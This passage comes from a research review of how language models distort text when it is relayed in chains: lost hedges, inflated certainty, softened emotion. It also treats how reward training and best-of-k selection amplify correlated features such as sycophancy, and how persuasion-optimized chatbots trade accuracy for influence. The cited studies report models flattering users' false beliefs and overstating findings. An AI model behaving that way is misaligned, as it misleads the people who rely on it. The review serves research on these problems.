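One difference from the human results was that ChatGPT clearly favored Nancy's affair with her professor over her trip to the swimming pool, while people had retold both about equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suspect that ChatGPT responded to the emotion in the gossip rather than to social information as such. The design may also have contributed. People had received the stories about Nancy separately, whereas ChatGPT received them as one long story, in which the affair appeared alongside details such as a broken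 alarm clock and the weather in Colorado. A human editor who had to shorten that story would probably favor the affair too.

The other difference was that ChatGPT favored stereotypical details from the first step, whereas in Kashima's chains they took the lead only later.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to ChatGPT's training text, which they say contains more of the content people prefer to remember and repeat. They also conclude that the biases seen in laboratories exist across a very wide range of human culture, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* interprets the result the same way. The training-text explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes. ChatGPT had already been post-trained on human ratings, and asking for a summary favors content that drives the plot.

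The experiment also doesn't show that ChatGPT amplified anything, because no group of people retold the stories with the same request and number of steps. ChatGPT's answers varied little, so the five chains for each story mostly repeated one another, and the evidence for several of the biases effectively comes from a single story.

### Where long chains settle

Three steps may be too few to show where a text ends up. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The chains started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language),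 positivity, reading difficulty and length.

The researchers wanted to know whether these chains had cultural attractors, forms toward which texts drift wherever they start. For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is 1, the differences between the original texts survive in full. If *s* is 0, all texts end up with the same value. Now suppose that another 50 steps would follow the same line. A text will stay where it is only if its value *L* satisfies *L* = *I* + *s* × *L*, which gives

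*L* = *I* / (1 − *s*).

*L* is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, the fraction of the distance to *L* that a text covers in 50 steps.

Positivity, for instance, runs from −1 to 1. If we invent the values *I* = 0.12 and *s* = 0.7, the attractor would be at 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 and have a strength of 0.3. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would be at −0.23 after 50 steps and at about −0.04 after 100.

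By this definition, an attractor exists whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. That was true in every case, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its existence. A straight line also allows only one attractor. With the Llama 3 models, texts ended up in two clusters of positivity, and the attractor's estimated position could fall between them, where there are few texts.

Attraction was stronger when the task gave the models more freedom. It was strongest when they continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and it quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity mostly kept its original spread when the models only had to rephrase, so a gloomy article could stay gloomy.

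Results from the first step sometimes predicted later results poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Developers who test only single answers would miss this reversal.

The drift resembles a prediction from research on iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), such chains should move toward what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. Bartlett's participants similarly made unfamiliar stories more familiar. Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that models have expectations as people do, and their method doesn't require that assumption.

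### A news story after a hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After the hundredth step, the researchers instead asked the model to share the information with a human reader.

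One text was a news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. Of its 26 items of information, an average of 8.8 (34%) survived. Almost all of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, as the article shrank from 195 words toward about 50. The final step for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost information.

The city's name survived in every chain, the cost in most, and the council's vote in 30%. Quotes, percentages and hedges (words such as "likely" that mark a claim as uncertain) disappeared fastest, and half of the hedges were gone after one step. A reader at the end of the chain would know roughly what the city was planning, but not who objected or how sure anyone was.

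The losses probably leveled off because a 50-word message contains little that a model would treat as unimportant. Losses may not level off in longer tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents repeatedly, and errors were still accumulating after 100 edits. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored below 60% by then. Every edit requires a change, which can damage the document further.

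### Does a relay make claims sound more certain?

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the lost hedges that tentative claims can turn into firm ones. For example, a councilman in the article argues that the budget is "likely to increase", which could become "will increase" when relayed. But the article had only two hedges, and some of its claims disappeared just as quickly. The hedges may therefore have disappeared along with the claims they qualified, which wouldn't make anything sound more certain.

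Their next experiment measured certainty directly. They wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". A language model rated from 0 to 10 how certain each version sounded. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, but after 100 steps they had all converged on about 4.4, with the hedged versions becoming more certain and the confident ones less.

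The confident versions changed more, which Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute to a norm against overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the most confident version had further to move, since it started 2.8 points from where the texts settled and the most hedged one started only 2.0 points away.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a more lopsided pattern in real texts. They had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

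When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of sentences in the radiology reports that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one step to 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all of the change happened in the first step.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Radiologists and scientists rarely call anything a mathematical fact. If models drift toward moderate confidence, and most careful writing is more hesitant than that, models will make most careful writing sound surer. But this can't fully explain the findings, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific sentences that already sounded confident.

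Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving the certainty of scientific findings when rewriting them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family.

Telling the models to preserve both meaning and certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of the sentences still changed. An average can therefore look unbiased while many individual claims are wrong. Certainty is also somewhat subjective. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to make the same comparisons, and their answers agreed only weakly, although the judging model came closer to the group's average than a typical person did.

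Journalists exaggerate too, but by the same measure, their news stories about these findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This is the closest thing here to a test of amplification, but the comparison is loose because the journalists were writing real articles and may have known more about the research than a single sentence conveyed.

Some of the extra confidence may come from which part of a paper the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A model limited to the abstract by a paywall might therefore overstate a finding even if it relays the abstract accurately.

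### Competing arguments

Relaying a text can also change which arguments a reader sees. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text had one strong and one weak argument on each side. They counted an argument as strong if it comes to mind easily and seems relevant to most people. The strong argument for the apartments was affordable housing, and the weak one was lower carbon emissions.

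The researchers counted how many of each argument's eight key phrases remained after 100 steps. When all four arguments were in the same text, 25% of the phrases from strong arguments remained, compared with 14% from weak ones. When each argument was in a separate text, strength made little difference. The argument about emissions kept 34% of its phrases on its own but 14% alongside the others, while the free speech argument for hosting the speaker kept 18% on its own and 27% alongside the others. Arguments for and against the proposals were preserved about equally well.

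On average, the weak arguments lost 15 percentage points under competition and the strong ones lost 3. With only eight arguments, the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The test is also somewhat circular, because the researchers checked the strength of these particular arguments by asking another language model, although the classification builds on earlier experiments in which similar arguments moved people's opinions. If the classification is right, a relay can select the more persuasive arguments even when nobody has asked for persuasion.

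Disagreement can also disappear when a model relays a text. Another text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data and the drawbacks of each. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the messages still mentioned a trade-off. Lists and talk of frameworks replaced phrases like "one perspective". The messages seldom took sides, but they no longer made clear that people disagreed. The count of surviving views relied on keywords, so it may have missed some that the model had reworded.

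### Anger survives, disgust doesn't

To test how relaying affects emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts in the voice of someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle for a new one, each expressing a different emotion. Another language model then identified the main emotion in the relayed versions.

| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After the final step for a human reader |
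|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

After 100 steps between machines, most of the disgusted posts had become hopeful (61%) or anxious (33%), but anger and anxiety had survived almost completely. When the model was then told to address a human, that single step turned 55% of the anxious posts and 37% of the angry ones hopeful. The new instruction must therefore have caused the shift.

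Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model had learned to equate being helpful to people with being positive, but they didn't test this. If a company had one model summarize complaints for another, the summary might keep most of the customers' anger, but the second model might remove it when writing to the manager.

The judging model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no "neutral" option. It would probably label a plain announcement of a new job in a new city as hopeful, so the table may overstate how much hope relaying added. Separate ratings of how positive each post sounded partly address this. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is very positive, the anxious post ended at 5.1, so it did become positive. The angry post ended at 3.7, which is still slightly negative.

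The loss of disgust is harder to interpret because only one post expressed it. That post called the company a "revolting cesspool" and its people vile. The model may have removed the disgust along with the insults, much as the models in Perez and colleagues' chains removed toxicity. But the angry post expressed a hope that the office would burn to the ground, and the model kept the anger. If the pattern holds for other texts, a relay would weaken moral outrage, which combines anger and disgust, without eliminating it.

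In a related experiment, the same news came in five versions, from a flat announcement to one that began "I'M SHAKING." The emotional intensity of the most excited version fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, while that of a moderately emotional version fell only from 4.0 to 3.2. These posts also became less positive, and one in which the writer was both "thrilled" and "terrified" ended up slightly negative. So the model doesn't make everything more cheerful, and when a post mixes good and bad feelings, the bad ones may last longer.

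### How people react to relayed text

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of five studies. Some read an original text, and others read a version that had gone through all 100 steps and the final step for a human reader. The results in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the factual questions.

| Measure | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions about the libraries | 81% | 42% |
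| Credibility of the hedged text about sweeteners | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Credibility of the assertive text about sweeteners | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Willingness to share the hedged text | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fairness of the text about the campus speaker | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Genuineness of a highly emotional post | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Expectation that this post "will stick with me" | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The relay's effects thus differed by stage of transmission. People found the relayed texts about sweeteners more believable and were more willing to pass them on, but they found the relayed emotional post less memorable. The factual questions measured what the texts contained more than how well people remembered them. Of those who read the relayed article, 78% knew the cost of the renovation, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% knew which councilman had objected.

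The relay showed little sign of changing anyone's mind. Support for the libraries and for hosting the speaker didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people were no more willing to use sweeteners. Readers of the relayed text about the speaker were less confident in their opinion than readers of the original (4.6 against 5.3) and considered safety more important (4.4 against 4.0 on a five-point scale). The argument about violence at such events had survived the relay particularly well.

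Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that relayed text seems more authoritative than it should, but they report credibility ratings only for the texts about sweeteners. They wrote the originals of those texts to sound unusually hesitant or unusually sure, so almost any moderate rewrite might have seemed more credible. Readers also noticed flaws in other relayed texts, finding the library article less informative, the political text less balanced and the emotional posts less genuine. No group read a version relayed by people, so the study can't show whether a machine does more damage than a chain of people would.

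### Why the studies disagree about bad news

In a 2023 study, ChatGPT kept more bad events than good ones when relaying a text. In a 2026 study, Gemini softened negative emotions, especially for human readers. These findings may not conflict, because the studies differ in many ways, and nobody seems to have varied those differences one at a time.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted the events a retelling kept, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated its tone. These measures can give different results for a retelling such as "A man stole an old woman's bag, but Sarah still enjoyed her trip", which keeps the bad event but sounds fairly cheerful. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people judged the emotion of whole retellings, and the emotion stayed stable in ChatGPT's versions. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT may keep negative details but add other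 material that balances them, which a checklist of original items would miss.

The texts also differed in that Sarah's story contained both good and bad events, so ChatGPT had to choose which to keep, while each of Gemini's five emotional posts had one dominant emotion and little to compete with it. Such competition mattered a great deal for Gemini's political arguments, and it could matter for bad news too. The Gemini experiments didn't test whether it would keep more of the bad events in a story like Sarah's.

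Other studies, in which a model rewrites a text only once, suggest that the direction depends on the kind of text:

- In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of news interviews shifted from neutral to negative about as often as from negative to neutral. Summaries of product reviews most often shifted from positive to neutral.
- In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 tended to make arguments more neutral when it rewrote them.
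- In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that edited essays added positive language, but they added negative language as well, though less of it.

The instructions are another likely cause. ChatGPT had to shorten a story, whereas Gemini had to pass on what was important and then address a human. The instruction to address a human had a large effect on anxiety, so wording can matter. But no one has given Gemini's instructions to ChatGPT or asked Gemini to summarize Sarah's story. Message format is another possible cause. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that earlier relay experiments, including those by Perez and colleagues and by Ghafouri and Ferrara, kept it fixed.

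Chain length is a less likely explanation, because ChatGPT's bias appeared at the first step and most of the disgust in Gemini's versions had disappeared by the tenth.

Post-training is a plausible cause of these biases, since developers have spent years making models more helpful and pleasant, but the evidence is mixed. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training and found no clear shift in the level of positivity at which texts settled, although the pull on texts' toxicity was stronger afterward. Those models are now old, and the comparison didn't include a final message to a human, which is where Gemini's optimism was strongest. Belem and colleagues list post-training as a possible cause of inflated certainty but didn't test it.

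No one seems to have published a rerun of the five 2023 experiments on a current model. Researchers could do this fairly easily by giving the original stories to a new model with both the old and the new instructions, then counting the events it keeps and rating the tone of its output. If the model kept the theft of the bag but described the trip as delightful, the findings of both studies would be correct.

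## How optimizing for uptake changes what a model says

The models in the relay experiments were not rewarded for making a text popular, but a company can add that reward. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write ads that people click on. Advertisers had often run the same ad with several texts, so Meta could see which got more clicks. It trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the ad-writing model to get high scores from the reward model.

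The model tended to write ads that were too long, so Meta also had to add a penalty for length. Long ads presumably tended to score well, even though nobody had set out to reward them. Negativity, outrage or any other kind of content could increase in the same way.

### The effect of training on each message

Suppose the original model writes message *x* with probability *p*₀(*x*), and the reward model gives the message a score *r*(*x*). A model trained only to get the highest score might end up writing the same message over and over. Developers therefore usually penalize it for moving away from the original model, and look for the *p* that maximizes

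average score − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) over the messages the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

The best possible solution is

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two messages are equally likely at first and one scores β points higher, it ends up *e* (about 2.72) times as likely as the other. A message that the original model would never write still has a probability of zero.

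Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any model *q*, the quantity to maximize equals β log *Z* − β KL(*q* ‖ *p*), where *p* is the solution above. The first term is the same for every *q*. The second is never positive and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so no other model does as well.

### Why unrewarded features change too

Let *z*(*x*) be any measurable feature of a message, such as its length, or 1 if the message is negative and 0 if it isn't. Under the new model, the average of *z* is

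E₀[*z* × exp(*r*/β)] / E₀[exp(*r*/β)],

where E₀ means an average over the original model's messages. If the training is gentle, *r*/β is small and exp(*r*/β) is approximately 1 + *r*/β. Substituting this and dropping the smaller terms gives

change in the average of *z* ≈ Cov(*z*, *r*)/β.

The covariance is positive if messages with more of the feature tend to score higher, and negative if they tend to score lower. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result and an exact version for stronger training, which replaces *r* with exp(*r*/β).

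For a feature that a message either has or lacks, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap in average score between messages with and without it, where *p* is the share that have it. Suppose 30% of a model's messages are negative, and these score 0.1β higher on average than the rest. The negative share then rises by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. If only 1% were negative, the same gap would raise their share by about 0.1 points, because training would have few negative messages to favor.

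A feature can spread without helping a message score well, because only its correlation with the score matters. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking". In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded only answer quality. An irrelevant trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative.

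They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were correct at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost all of them, even in a test where every suggestion was wrong. When they were correct 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model ended up ignoring them. Because following a good suggestion does help the model answer correctly, the simulation is the cleaner example of a feature that spreads without causing the reward.

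Training a model for uptake reinforces features of its messages that correlate with the uptake score, whether or not they cause people to share. Burton and colleagues objected to moral contagion, a theory about why people share, by showing that the letters X, Y and Z also predict retweets. That is a good objection to the theory, but if the letter Y correlates with the score in a model's own messages, training will make the model use more words containing it. Conversely, an experiment that isolates the effect of a negative word doesn't settle whether training will increase negativity. If a model's cheerful messages happen to be better written than its gloomy ones, training could make it more cheerful even though readers prefer bad news.

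Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in reward scores between two kinds of answers predicts which kind becomes more common. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting for high scores made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

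Strong training can reverse the direction that the averages predict, because exp(*r*/β) gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every neutral message scores 1, while 90% of the negative ones score 0 and the remaining 10% score 5. The negative messages have the lower average (0.5), so gentle training (β = 10) reduces the odds of a negative message by about 4%. Strong training (β = 1) makes those odds nearly six times as high as before training, because of the few messages that score 5.

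### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model. In best-of-*k* selection, the model writes *k* drafts, the reward model scores them, and the reader sees only the one with the highest score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method to make chatbots more persuasive, choosing from at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation.

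*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a model that has two equally likely outputs. The worse output is selected only if all *k* drafts produce it, so the better one appears with probability 1 − 1/2^*k*. The same reasoning applies to unequal probabilities. If a model writes a negative draft 30% of the time and negative drafts always score higher, the reader gets a negative message 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 99% with twelve. If negativity is unrelated to the score, the figure stays at 30% for any number of drafts.

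Most cases fall in between. Let *U*(*x*) be the share of the original model's messages that score no higher than *x*. The chance that *x* beats *k* − 1 other drafts is then *U*(*x*)^(*k*−1), and Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the average of *z* = *k* × Cov(*z*, *U*^(*k*−1)).

This is again a covariance between the feature and success, but only the ranking of the drafts matters, so doubling all the scores would change nothing. In training, doubling them would have the same effect as halving β.

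Choosing the best of several drafts helps only if the drafts differ. Hackenburg and colleagues found smaller gains with models that the large AI companies had already post-trained, and suggest that those models' replies may have been too similar. Best-of-*k* also can't move a model very far. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the original model is at most log *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 3.6 for 100.

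The two routes can also be combined. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences to choose between messages, then trained the model on the winners. The trained model then writes more like the earlier winners, so repeated rounds could change its writing much more than a single selection would.

### Adding the human retellings

People change the mixture again as they pass messages on. In an example with invented numbers, a message has a negative and a neutral version, and people who write it themselves choose the negative one 30% of the time. Each retelling multiplies the odds of the negative version by 1.2, whether because people prefer to repeat it or because they make neutral versions negative.

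If the negative version of a message starts with a 30% share, its odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Each retelling multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after three retellings they are 0.74, which is a share of 43%. If a model also starts at 30%, but its training gives every negative message β more points than every neutral one, the training multiplies the odds by *e* before any retelling. The model then writes the negative version 54% of the time, and three retellings raise that version's share to 67%.

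The effects are easier to compare on the log-odds scale, where multiplying becomes adding:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + score gap/β + number of retellings × log 1.2.

| Who writes the message | Starting log-odds | Added by the reward | Added by three retellings | Final log-odds | Final negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 30% negative | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Model, 30% negative, rewarded for negativity | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 67% |
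| Model, 15% negative, no such reward | −1.7 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Model, 15% negative, rewarded for negativity | −1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 45% |

The model in the second row amplifies negativity, since its messages end up more negative than the human ones. The model in the third row reduces negativity, even though people prefer the negative version as strongly as before. In the last row, training on the reward makes the model much more negative, but the model starts out so mild that its final messages are about as negative as the human ones.

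In this example, the reward has the same effect as five or six retellings. But the reward acts only once, while people's bias acts at every retelling. After 20 retellings, the shares in the first three rows would be 94%, 98% and 87%, so the writer would make little difference.

Multiplying the odds by a constant is close to a standard model of content bias. In *Model 3*, part of a tutorial on cultural evolution, each person who holds the unfavored version meets someone at random and switches with probability *s* if that person holds the favored one. The favored version's share then rises from *p* to *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*s*. With *s* = 0.2, a share of 30% becomes 34.2% after one step, compared with 34.0% in the example above. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also appears in the effect of training. It makes the favored version spread slowly at first, fastest at a 50% share, and slowly again once few people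 are left to switch.

People can also undo what a reward selects for when they retell a message. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers who preferred to learn from those with the most complicated songs, but who forgot some of the surprising parts and replaced them with more obvious ones. Over 20 generations the songs became simpler despite this preference. Similarly, a reward might make a model include more exact figures, but people might drop nearly all of them by the third retelling.

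Developers can cancel an unwanted increase in a feature by subtracting points from messages that have it. In the example, taking β points off every negative message would exactly offset the reward for negativity. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty produces the model closest to the fully trained one, among all models that show the feature no more often than the original did. But the penalty requires a program that reliably recognizes the feature, and the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

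### Why the scored stage matters

The covariance depends on what the score measures. Suppose a health service asks a model for a post encouraging flu vaccination, and the model writes four drafts. The scores are again invented.

| Draft | Clicks per 100 views | Approval out of 10 | Points of belief change | Reshares per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hospitals are filling up with flu patients" | **5** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
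| "Selfish people who skip their flu shot endanger babies" | 4 | 3 | 1 | **8** |
| "Thank you for looking after your family this winter" | 2 | **8** | 1 | 2 |
| "What the vaccine trials found, in five numbers" | 1 | 5 | **4** | 3 |

A different draft ranks highest on each score. The first two drafts, which are negative, average three more clicks than the others but three fewer points of approval. If these drafts were typical, training for clicks would make the model more negative and training for approval would make it less so.

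The experiments on people suggest that real scores can conflict in this way. Given McLoughlin and colleagues' results, a score for reshares would probably favor outrage more than a score for belief would. Threatening content might do better with a score for belief than with one for clicks, because Fessler and colleagues' participants tended to believe warnings, while fearful words reduced clicks in Robertson and colleagues' analysis. But people wrote the texts in these studies, so the covariances in a model's own drafts could be different.

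Social media feeds are a real-world comparison, because ranking posts and showing the top few is much like best-of-*k*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users. Twitter's ranking, based on predicted engagement, selected more tweets that were emotional or hostile to the other political side than a feed of the latest tweets from accounts people followed. Users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but may have increased content that agreed with users' existing views.

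Developers may choose a score because it is easy to measure. Meta wanted to help advertisers sell things, but Jiang and colleagues explain that purchases are rare, which makes them a much noisier signal than clicks. Changes in belief are even harder to observe, since someone usually has to ask people before and after. Memory is probably the hardest, because platforms rarely find out what users remember a week later. Training may therefore give the least direct reward to the biases that transmission chains measure best.

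### Where the simple model fails

The worked example assumes that every retelling multiplies the odds by the same amount. But in the experiments the bias depended on the audience, and in Kashima's chains the advantage switched from surprising details to stereotypical ones partway through. The bias may also depend on how common each version already is. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) represents conformity by raising the number of people who have made each choice to a power α greater than 1.

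If we add conformity to the example, the model's contribution can determine which version wins, rather than just adding to people's bias. With α = 1.5, each retelling raises the odds to the power of 1.5 and then multiplies them by 1.2, which puts the tipping point at about 41%. A negative version that starts at 30% falls to 25% after one retelling and eventually disappears, despite people's preference for it. One that starts at 54% because of the reward rises to 60% after one retelling and eventually takes over.

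Another assumption is that a message's features are independent, so people treat an optimized negative message like any other negative message. But training changes many features at once. It might favor long negative messages full of figures, which people would garble, or short ones with a villain, which they would repeat almost word for word. Either way, the 1.2 that researchers measured with ordinary messages would be wrong for optimized ones.

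The example also assumes that the audience never adapts. Readers who have seen hundreds of alarming headlines may come to distrust them, as some news readers already do, and stop clicking. A reward model trained on last year's clicks would keep rewarding alarming headlines until someone retrained it.

Even with a fixed audience, the covariance changes as training changes the model. When Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a model, most of the changes leveled off after three to five training steps, although the model's answers continued to improve. Their equation accounts very accurately for each step after the fact, but they don't offer it as a forecast. The first-order formula is therefore most useful for predicting which way a feature will move at the start of training. To find out how far it moves, researchers have to measure it as training proceeds.

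## Optimizing a model to change minds in conversation

In the largest study of models that try to change beliefs, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

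A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points toward its position, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than that. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

### Facts, stories and moral appeals

Each model received one of eight prompts (written instructions) at random.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do |
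|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |
| Information | Present lots of facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the listener's core moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before offering arguments |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
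| Debate | Use the kinds of rhetoric found in British parliamentary debates |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other strategies |

The information prompt worked best, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which only told the model to be persuasive. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, so storytelling gained at most that much and was at least 0.9 points behind the information prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

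Facts also persuaded voters in an experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded them more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. This is a little surprising, since a candidate's character is social information and often a moral matter too. But participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which may have made them more demanding about evidence.

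The advantage of the information prompt did not appear in every experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested exactly the same prompt with 12,988 people and found no overall benefit. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13, and the small gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok models were within the margin of error. The experiment covered only two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some models may also argue from facts whenever they are asked to persuade, in which case the prompt would add little, but that wouldn't explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

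### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt worked by raising information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents here rose 9% last year" counts as one, while "nobody should have to live like this" does not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

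Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across all the conditions in the study, information density explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

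The correlation between a prompt's information density and its persuasiveness was 0.76, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. A bigger weakness is that the researchers randomized the prompts and not the claims themselves. A model told to use facts may also write longer replies, sound more knowledgeable or spend less time on small talk, and any of these could explain some of the persuasion.

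### Training on belief change

Hackenburg and colleagues optimized directly for belief change instead of only prompting a model to use a particular strategy. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's opinion, and used it to select the best of 12 or 20 drafts at each turn.

This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 points for two open models, a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. The small model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a model doesn't have to be large or expensive to persuade effectively. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average.

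The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points). A conversation can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, so a model may not learn much by copying it.

The reward model also increased the number of claims in the open models' conversations, by 1.15 on average, although nobody designed it to favor claims. But this increase is too small to explain most of the gain in persuasion. If each claim adds 0.30 points, as the comparison of prompts suggests, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough, because the claims the reward model selects may be more persuasive than average. Still, the reward model probably selected for something besides the number of claims. It could have been relevance, a friendlier tone,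 or claims that were more alarming or more moral, and we can't tell which by counting claims.

### The cost in accuracy

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Another version of GPT-4o, with web search, rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
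|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | No significant change | +4.9 percentage points |
| Information prompt instead of another prompt (GPT-4o, March 2025) | More persuasive | From 78% to 62% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.5 percentage points |

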